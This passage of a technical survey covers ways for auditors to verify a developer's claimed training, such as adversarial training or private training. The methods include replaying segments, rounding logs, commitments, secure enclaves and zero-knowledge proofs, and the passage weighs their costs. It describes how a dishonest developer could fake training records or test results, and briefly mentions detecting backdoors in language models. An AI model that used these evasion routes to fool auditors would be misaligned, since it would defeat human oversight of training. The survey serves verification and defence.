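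Xia and colleagues try to reduce the number of checks by checking suspicious steps more often. They rank steps by how much the reported loss changed and how far the weights moved, and sample the top-ranked steps more heavily. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of altered learning rate, compared with uniform sampling. For skipped updates that didn't stand out in the ranking, the audit took 38% longer. They chose the number of checks using their knowledge of which steps they had altered, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

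This ranking could help verify adversarial training, because the training loss should drop suddenly when the attack stops. But the developer reports the loss and could falsify it, so some checks have to be completely random.

### What the replays cost

A replay repeats the K + 1 passes per batch of the original training, or 11 for ten-step PGD. The replay without the attack adds only one pass per batch, so the two-way test takes about 9% more compute than a single replay. For noise augmentation, the test takes twice as much compute as a single replay, but each replay takes little.

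In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, 200 epochs took about 20 hours with the attack and two hours without it. Checking 29 one-epoch segments with and without the attack would take about 3.2 hours on the same hardware. If the developer had saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, checking 29 of these shorter segments would take 48 minutes, but the developer would have to keep 782 checkpoints. These would take up about 144 GB for a network with 23 million weights and one optimizer value per weight.

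An auditor can also save compute by replaying only the last layers. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) looks for backdoors in language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters by checking single steps during training. The auditor freezes the early layers, recomputes the update for the last ones and compares it with the developer's. This is about three times as fast as a full training step.

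This shortcut would save much less with PGD, because the auditor can apply it only to the final weight update. Each attack step still has to trace the gradient back through every layer to the pixels to alter the image. With ten attack steps, cutting the computation for the weight update to a third would save about 6% of the total.

### Why honest reruns differ

Because computers round the result of each addition, the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

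A graphics processor (GPU) splits large sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU divide the work differently. Srivastava and colleagues could repeat a training run exactly on one type of GPU, but the same software, seed and data order produced different networks on three different types.

The simplest remedy is to use the developer's type of GPU, with software settings that fix the order of the calculations. Xia and colleagues used deterministic settings to reproduce 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. If replay is exact, h is zero and the auditor only has to check which replay matches.

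Such settings don't always work, though. When Jia and colleagues tried PyTorch's deterministic options in 2021, the difference after a complete rerun of the ResNet-20 fell only from 95.5% to 56.9%. The options also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. For a ResNet-50, they didn't reduce the difference at all.

### Rounding logs

Srivastava and colleagues found a way to get identical results on different types of GPU:

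1. The developer trains with 64-bit numbers and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits. Hardware differences begin in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes them.
2. Sometimes a value lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and one GPU rounds it up while the other rounds it down. In the same way, 2.4999 rounds to 2 and 2.5001 to 3. For values near such a halfway point, the developer logs the direction of rounding.
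3. The auditor repeats the training and copies the logged direction wherever the two would otherwise disagree.

The method gave identical weights for every pairing of the three GPU types, both for a ResNet-50 with 23 million parameters and for a GPT-2 language model with 117 million. In the prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

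Even after compression, the log took up at least 91 MB per training step for the ResNet-50 and 18 MB for GPT-2. The ResNet-50 run had about 78,200 steps, for a total of 7.1 TB. Ten-step PGD would produce about 11 times as many layer outputs, so its log could reach 78 TB. The auditor needed only about 25 corrections per step for the ResNet-50, but the developer can't tell in advance which log entries the auditor will need.

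Srivastava and colleagues report that their rounding log for GPT-2 needs less than 1/140 of the storage of proof-of-learning. This comparison assumes that proof-of-learning saves 2.78 GB of weights at every step. If proof-of-learning saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, it would need only 2.8 MB per step on average, less than the rounding log. The log's real advantage is that it makes the replay exact.

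An exact replay also makes disputes easier to settle. The developer and the auditor can each combine the hashes of all their checkpoints in a Merkle tree, where every hash covers the two below it and a single hash at the top covers everything. If the top hashes differ, the two sides follow the mismatch down the tree to the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 78,200 checkpoints, this takes about 17 comparisons, and a judge then has to rerun only one step. But the auditor must first repeat the whole run, so this suits a serious dispute better than a routine audit.

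### Accepting small differences

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measure how much honest replays differ. They run the declared training on different types of GPU, compare the gradients and set limits that nearly all honest differences stay within. They use gradients because later operations, such as clipping large updates, can hide a deviation in the weights. They set limits for many percentiles of the differences because a single overall distance can miss a large deviation in a few weights.

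With fixed training settings, the method wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of honest training. This rate was at most 1.1% when Su and colleagues reused the limits for other datasets, layers or GPUs. The method caught every shortcut they tested, including dropped data, outdated updates and altered inputs. It isn't designed to catch deviations that stay within the limits or attacks on the optimizer's saved state. Leaving out PGD would change the gradients throughout a segment and probably exceed the limits, but Su and colleagues didn't test this.

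### What commitments add

Nguyen and colleagues note that other researchers have constructed false records that pass the original proof-of-learning checks, with less computation than honest training. Newer schemes make this harder by requiring a commitment, in which the developer hands over a hash of the records before anyone knows which segments the auditor will check. The hash fixes the records' content without revealing it.

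A commitment at the end of training stops the developer from changing the record to suit the audit. Commitments during training also show that each part of the record existed by a certain time, so the developer can't write the whole record after seeing the finished model. As with a hash chain, the record can still be false, so the auditor has to replay some of it.

In SciCheck, the developer commits to the checkpoints after every epoch, learns which segments the auditor wants and deletes the rest. This reduces storage by a factor of 5 to 17. However, the formula for the detection rate holds only if the choice of segments stays secret until the developer has committed to the whole run. If the auditor has a fixed number of checks and uses them all early, the developer knows nobody will check the remaining epochs. Choosing each segment independently with a fixed probability would avoid this,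 because the developer could learn nothing about later choices from earlier ones.

Commitments can cover the random numbers too. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes proof of training data, in which a hash of the whole dataset and a short random number determines the seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single example gives a completely different order, so the developer can't adjust the data to produce a particular update. A developer could derive the noise and the attacks' starting points from the same seed, and would then be unable to choose convenient ones.

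Rerunning parts of the training doesn't reveal training that the developer never declared. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips should occasionally save a copy of the weights held in their memory. The developer would later have to match each copy to a declared training run.

### Proof of training data and the 2026 schemes

In most of these schemes, someone other than the developer replays the training. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, instead use software that runs alongside the training on the developer's own machines. For every update, it records a fingerprint of the weights before and after, and hashes of the optimizer state and the data. It also immediately replays randomly chosen updates. If it replayed 1% of updates, the probability of missing all of 1,000 false ones would be about 0.00004.

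The software makes the fingerprint by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed matrix with fewer columns. The fingerprint is smaller than the original weights, but a change to only a few weights will almost certainly change it. A developer who wants to alter the weights without changing the fingerprint has to alter many of them at once, which a replay is more likely to reveal.

| Scheme | What the developer commits to | Who replays | Reported cost | Largest model tested | What users must trust |
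|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of training data, Choi and colleagues | A seed derived from the dataset, plus checkpoints | The auditor | 1.3% of training compute, without replays | 1 billion parameters | The auditor to keep the data and weights secret |
| OVIG, Su and colleagues | Checkpoints at the ends of segments, with a hash on a blockchain | A committee | 14.3% extra compute, without measuring the limits | Qwen3; also vision and diffusion models | Most of the committee, and whoever measured the limits |
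| ReplayAudit, Xia and colleagues | A record of every step and regular full checkpoints | The client or its auditor | Audit time from 67% below to 38% above that of uniform sampling | 7 billion for the audit, 14 billion for exact replay | The auditor with the data and weights |
| SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues | One hash per epoch, covering all its checkpoints | Another scientist | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining | 500,000 parameters | The scientist who checks the run |
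| Training Witnesses, Liu and Sharma | Fingerprints and hashes for every update | Software on the developer's machines | At most 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory | 2.02 billion parameters | A protected software module |

The amounts of computation aren't directly comparable, because most of SciCheck's goes into a complete reference run by the second scientist, who compares its gradient statistics with the developer's. The replays took less than 1.5 seconds per submission on these very small networks and accounted for most of the accuracy in detecting the attacks tested. Comparing gradient statistics couldn't detect made-up runs that copied genuine statistics. An auditor checking only one training step could probably do without the reference run.

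Training Witnesses needs the least work from the auditor but the most trust in software. The module that signs the records runs on a computer the developer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume the developer can't copy, imitate or alter it without breaking the record. A developer who managed to do so could sign false records. Secure hardware or a cryptographic proof could replace this assumption, but would require more resources.

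To apply the scheme to adversarial training, the developer would also need to define an update carefully. The developer declares an update function, and the software checks that each replayed update follows it. If this function contains the PGD loop, a replay repeats the attack. If other code creates the altered images first and passes them to the function as data, the auditor can confirm from the record only that the network trained on those images, and would need separate evidence that they came from an attack on the current weights.

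### Testing for memorized data

Choi and colleagues keep the cost low by replaying only suspicious segments and testing the others without any training. They found that a language model does unusually well on text it has just trained on. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they measure

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

M should rise at the checkpoint right after the model trains on d, then slowly decline. If it doesn't rise, the checkpoint probably didn't come from the stated data. In tests on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, checking a 1% sample of the data was enough to expose several kinds of false record. The pattern also appeared in Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters and was clearer in larger models.

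This test can't replace the two-way test, because it shows which examples the network trained on but not whether an attack altered them first. A network that trained on an altered image will probably also do better on the original. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss small amounts of undeclared data, including enough to plant a backdoor. Their rule for the seed doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the data doesn't exist before training starts.

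### Replaying models that vote

Replay is particularly useful for the voting defences against poisoning, because their certificates depend on which data each model trained on. Training all 51 models of a fixed partition takes about as much compute as one ordinary run, so an auditor could replay 22 of them from start to finish with about 43% of that compute.

Suppose all 22 models match their records and were trained only on their own part of the data. If five or more of the 51 models had been trained on other data, the auditor would have had about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that at most four models were trained on other data.

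This is enough to correct the certificates. In the worst case, a single poisoned example could change the votes of all four of those models, as well as the vote of the model whose part contains it. Ten inserted examples could then affect 14 models instead of ten. The auditor therefore subtracts four from the number of insertions that each certificate covers. A vote of 36 to 15, which would otherwise be safe against ten insertions, is then safe against six.

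## Can secure hardware or cryptographic proofs replace rerunning?

Secure hardware can replace rerunning for small models, if the auditor trusts the company that makes the chip. Cryptographic proofs don't require that trust, but they still take far too much computation for a full run of adversarial training. Both methods are meant for auditors who aren't allowed to see the weights or the training data, which they would normally need to rerun training.

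### What the hardware measures and signs

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about which code ran on which data. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, use Intel's SGX enclaves to attest facts about models. To attest training, their system works as follows:

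1. **Measurement.** When the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash of its initial memory. This hash also covers the training code and software libraries.
2. **Training.** The enclave reads and hashes the training data, the architecture and the settings, then trains the model.
3. **Signature.** The enclave hashes the finished model. The hardware signs this hash together with the others, using a key that the developer can't normally extract.
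4. **Check.** The auditor verifies the signature with Intel's certificates and compares the code hash with the hash of code that someone has reviewed.

If the released model's hash matches the attested one, the model came from the attested run, so a developer can't train one network with PGD and release another under the same attestation.

Duddu and colleagues trained six models with 12,000 to 14.7 million parameters. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to training time, and added 1.4 seconds to the largest model's run of almost 11 hours. But the baseline was also training inside an enclave, so these figures leave out any slowdown from the enclave itself.

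The 11-hour run went through 11,852 small photographs only ten times, because the enclave used an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. Ten-step PGD would need 11 times as many passes through the network, so the same run would take about five days.

GPUs with enclave support are still uncommon. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only the newest platforms, such as Nvidia's B200, fully support protected training across CPU and GPU. The older H100 and H200 slow down a lot when they exchange encrypted data with the CPU, and the A100 has no enclave support.

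The auditor also has to trust the chip maker. Someone who obtained a signing key could attest to a training run that never happened, and Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that leaked keys would undermine their system. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, object that only a few companies make such chips, which is a problem for agreements between countries that don't trust the same suppliers.

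### Testing robustness inside an enclave

Laminator can also attest a model's robust accuracy. One step uses a stated ε to create adversarial examples from a test set, and another measures the model's accuracy on them. Duddu and colleagues define this attestation but don't report how long it takes. The inputs they list for the first step don't include the tested model, so an auditor should check that the code attacks that model. Examples made on another network would usually be weaker, which would make the measured robust accuracy too high.

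Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a test procedure for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other:

1. The enclave starts from a public software image, creates an encryption key and attests to both.
2. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and data.
3. The enclave runs the tests and outputs a single overall result.
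4. It signs a statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and publishes it in a public log.

This arrangement suits robustness tests well because the auditor's code can run white-box attacks, which need the model's weights, without showing the weights to the auditor. It also hides the test images from the developer, which prevents the fraud that Voráček and Hein demonstrated with a classifier that recognises test images.

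The prototype ran a compressed, 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, so its users have to trust Amazon. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give a factor of 21.7, but that matches the cost of the ordinary processor relative to the GPU.

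Speed is a greater obstacle than price when running adaptive attacks in the enclave. Suppose an auditor tests 80 tasks with up to 800 attempts each, as in SecPO's agent tests, and each attempt takes 100 tokens. At the enclave's 1.84 tokens per second, the full test would cost about $370 but take 40 days, compared with about nine hours on the GPU.

The compressed model also scored lower on a general-knowledge test, at 51.4% versus 58.9% for the full-precision model. Compression could change robustness too, so an attested result for the compressed model doesn't necessarily apply to the full-precision one.

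For randomized smoothing, the auditor needs attestations of predictions, because the vote takes place when the system answers a query. Laminator can attest a single prediction. For its largest image model, this added 127 milliseconds to the original 352, or about 36%. A vote over 100 noisy copies would need only one signature, so the overhead should fall to about 7%.

### What a proof of training establishes

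A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the general technique. Applied to training, it has four steps:

1. The developer commits to the starting weights and the training data.
2. Software translates one update, including the forward and backward passes, into equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime.
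3. The developer proves that the committed weights and data, and all the values calculated from them, satisfy these equations.
4. The developer commits to the new weights, which are the starting point for the next update.

If there is a valid proof for every update, the final weights must follow from the committed data and the declared training procedure.

The auditor doesn't have to repeat the calculation. Each entry in a matrix product, for example, is a long sum, and a method called sumcheck lets the developer prove a sum of a billion terms in about 30 short rounds. The auditor sends a random number in each round, and a false sum will almost certainly fail one of the checks.

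The developer does much more work, because the proof has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters, the proof software allocates about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, although not all at once.

### Measured costs and model sizes

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the resources used by several earlier systems. Garg and colleagues published the first practical proofs of training in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple type of classifier. Kaizen and ZKAudit followed in 2024 with proofs for image networks. *zkDL* (2023) reports much faster proofs than Kaizen for a network of about the same size.

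Two newer systems, *VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), produce proofs of language model fine-tuning. They cover only methods that train a small added component, called an adapter, and leave the original weights unchanged.

| System | What the time covers | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Training | Logistic regression, 1,000 parameters | 600 s, plus 3,690 s for commitments |
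| *zkDL* | One update | 8-layer network, 10 million parameters | Under 1 s |
| ZKAudit | One update | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million parameters | 328 s |
| Kaizen | One update | VGG-11, 10.1 million parameters | 882 s, plus 218 s for commitments |
| *VeriLoRA* | One adapter update | Language models, 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 s |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One adapter update | Language model, 2,048 tokens of input | 16.8–31.2 s |

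The systems in the table are far from covering a full training run. At 882 seconds per update, proving a run as long as the ResNet-50 run that Srivastava and colleagues replayed (78,200 updates) would take about 2.2 years on one machine. The table doesn't show which system is the most efficient, because they ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things.

The parameter counts of the fine-tuning systems, which run into the billions, are also misleading, because most of those parameters never change. Even with most parameters fixed, Xia and colleagues found that proving an update to a 7-billion-parameter model with VeriLoRA took between 5,000 and 11,100 times as long as the update itself.

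### Why adversarial training is harder to prove

There appear to be no published proving times for adversarial training, but the algorithm allows an estimate. Ten-step PGD needs 11 passes per update. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of passes, Kaizen's 882 seconds would become 2.7 hours, and the full run would take about 24 years to prove. The true factor should be somewhat lower than 11, because the attack steps don't need gradients for the weights.

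The proof must also cover the sign and projection operations. Arithmetic modulo a prime has no negative numbers, so modulo 101, −3 becomes 98. To prove that a gradient is negative, the developer has to show which half of the range its number falls in, for instance with a lookup table. The projection needs similar comparisons with the upper and lower limits.

Ten steps on a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images need about 20 million checks, counting one sign and four comparisons per pixel value at each step. The network's activation functions already require many such checks in every pass, so the extra passes probably add more work than the signs and projections.

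Rounding could weaken the attack. Most proof systems replace a GPU's floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones, which have a set number of digits after the point. With 16 binary digits after the point, the smallest step is about 0.000015. A gradient of 0.000001 would round to zero, and PGD, which uses the gradient's sign, would leave that pixel unchanged. Multiplying the loss by a large constant before computing the gradients would keep more small gradients from rounding to zero without changing their signs. The developer would also have to release the weights from the fixed-point run, because the proof doesn't cover a model trained with ordinary GPU arithmetic.

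Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic, but only for randomly chosen updates. They estimate that this would add about 2–10% to the cost of a large training run and that a first usable version is about 36 months away. They haven't built the system, and they call proving the backward pass for at least a million parameters its riskiest part. They write that nobody has done this yet, presumably meaning with floating-point arithmetic, since Kaizen and zkDL cover ten times as many parameters with simplified numbers.

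A developer could save most of the computation by not proving the attack steps. The developer would commit to the altered images and prove only that each one lies within ε of the original and that the network trained on it. But this doesn't show that the changes made the images harder for the network to classify. Images with random noise would also pass, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on such images gave almost no protection.

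### Proving that the noise is random

Noise augmentation computes each noisy image as x_noisy = x + η, where η is the noise. A proof of this equation shows that the developer added the chosen numbers correctly, but not that they came from a Gaussian distribution with the declared σ. The equation would hold even if the developer set every η to zero.

Ge and colleagues list ways to cheat with the noise in differentially private training, and most apply here too. A developer could use a smaller σ, reuse noise, make it predictable or add it only in some steps. An enclave prevents this if the attested code draws the noise inside the enclave.

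With a cryptographic proof, the developer and the auditor can choose the noise seed together. The developer commits to one random number, the auditor then sends another, and the two are combined into the seed, so neither side can control it. The proof must then cover both the generator that turns the seed into Gaussian noise and the step that adds the noise.

Proving a smoothing certificate would take much more work, because each certificate normally requires 100,000 runs of the network. If the proof for each run took one second, proving the certificate for a single image would take about 28 hours.

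### Differentially private training as a working model

The closest existing example of proving a protective step is differentially private training. At each update, it does the following:

1. It computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each training example.
2. It clips each gradient to a length of at most C, multiplying it by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖).
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, and uses the result to change the weights.

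Confidential-DPproof, published in 2024, lets an auditor confirm that a developer trained a model with the promised privacy guarantee, without revealing the model or the data (*PAC to the Future* (2026)). According to Liang and colleagues, this took 100 hours for a logistic regression with 41,000 parameters. The auditor had to stay online throughout and received no proof that others could check later. According to *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024), the auditor had to stay online because of the enormous number of equations involved.

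A newer system, VeriDP, proves that the clipping and the noise were applied, for models with up to 11.2 million parameters. It takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per training example on one processor core, and memory is its main limit.

Ge and colleagues use an enclave instead, but leave most of the computation to an ordinary GPU. The GPU computes and clips the gradients. The enclave draws the noise, updates the weights and recomputes a random sample of the GPU's results. This added 4.4–14.9% to the training time for language models, whereas training entirely in the enclave took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on the GPU.

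The random checks can miss a few false updates. In the attacks Ge and colleagues tried, falsifying fewer than 50 updates, or at most 1% of a run, gave the developer little or no benefit. That result may not hold for adversarial training, where a short final stage on clean images could remove robustness. Each check would also have to repeat the whole PGD attack on the slower processor. Because PGD can magnify rounding differences, the enclave would have to accept larger deviations, which would make cheating easier.

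Differential privacy has another advantage over adversarial training. Its guarantee follows mathematically from the clipping, noise and data sampling, so a process claim about these steps supports a property claim about privacy. The voting defences against poisoning are similar, because their certificates follow from how the developer divided the data. But no theorem guarantees that PGD training will produce a robust network.

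### Proving a test result instead

The system of Liang and colleagues proves how a finished model performs, which avoids the computation needed to prove how it was trained. The developer first commits to the weights, then the auditor chooses the test texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. This order stops the developer from tuning the model to those texts.

Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof for 512 tokens would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. They added up benchmark times for separate operations instead of timing a complete proof.

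This would work for a fixed set of attacks, but an auditor without the weights can't run a white-box attack. If the developer runs it instead, the proof has to include every attack step, or the developer could choose a weak attack. An enclave is therefore more practical for robustness tests.

### Someone still has to read the code

Attestations and proofs can show that the declared code ran, but not that the code does what people want (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). If a developer trains a model in an enclave with `--adv-train 1` and `--eps 0`, the hardware will sign a valid attestation even though the training altered no images. Duddu and colleagues make the same point about differential privacy. An attestation confirms that the developer used it, but not that the developer implemented it correctly.

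The auditor therefore needs to see the code and settings even if the weights and data stay secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping the description of the training procedure private too, and giving the auditor only its hash. The developer can separately prove certain facts about the procedure, which for a claim of adversarial training would have to include the attack, its budget and the number of steps.

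Hidden data and weights also limit what the auditor can conclude. The auditor can use a hash to check that the training data hasn't changed, but not whether someone had poisoned it before it was hashed. Xia and colleagues warn that a developer can choose weights that make a large model behave like a much smaller one and still produce a valid proof that the large model ran.

The auditor can do most of the one-batch tests for adversarial training without the developer's secrets, by running the attested code on public images with a network trained for the purpose.
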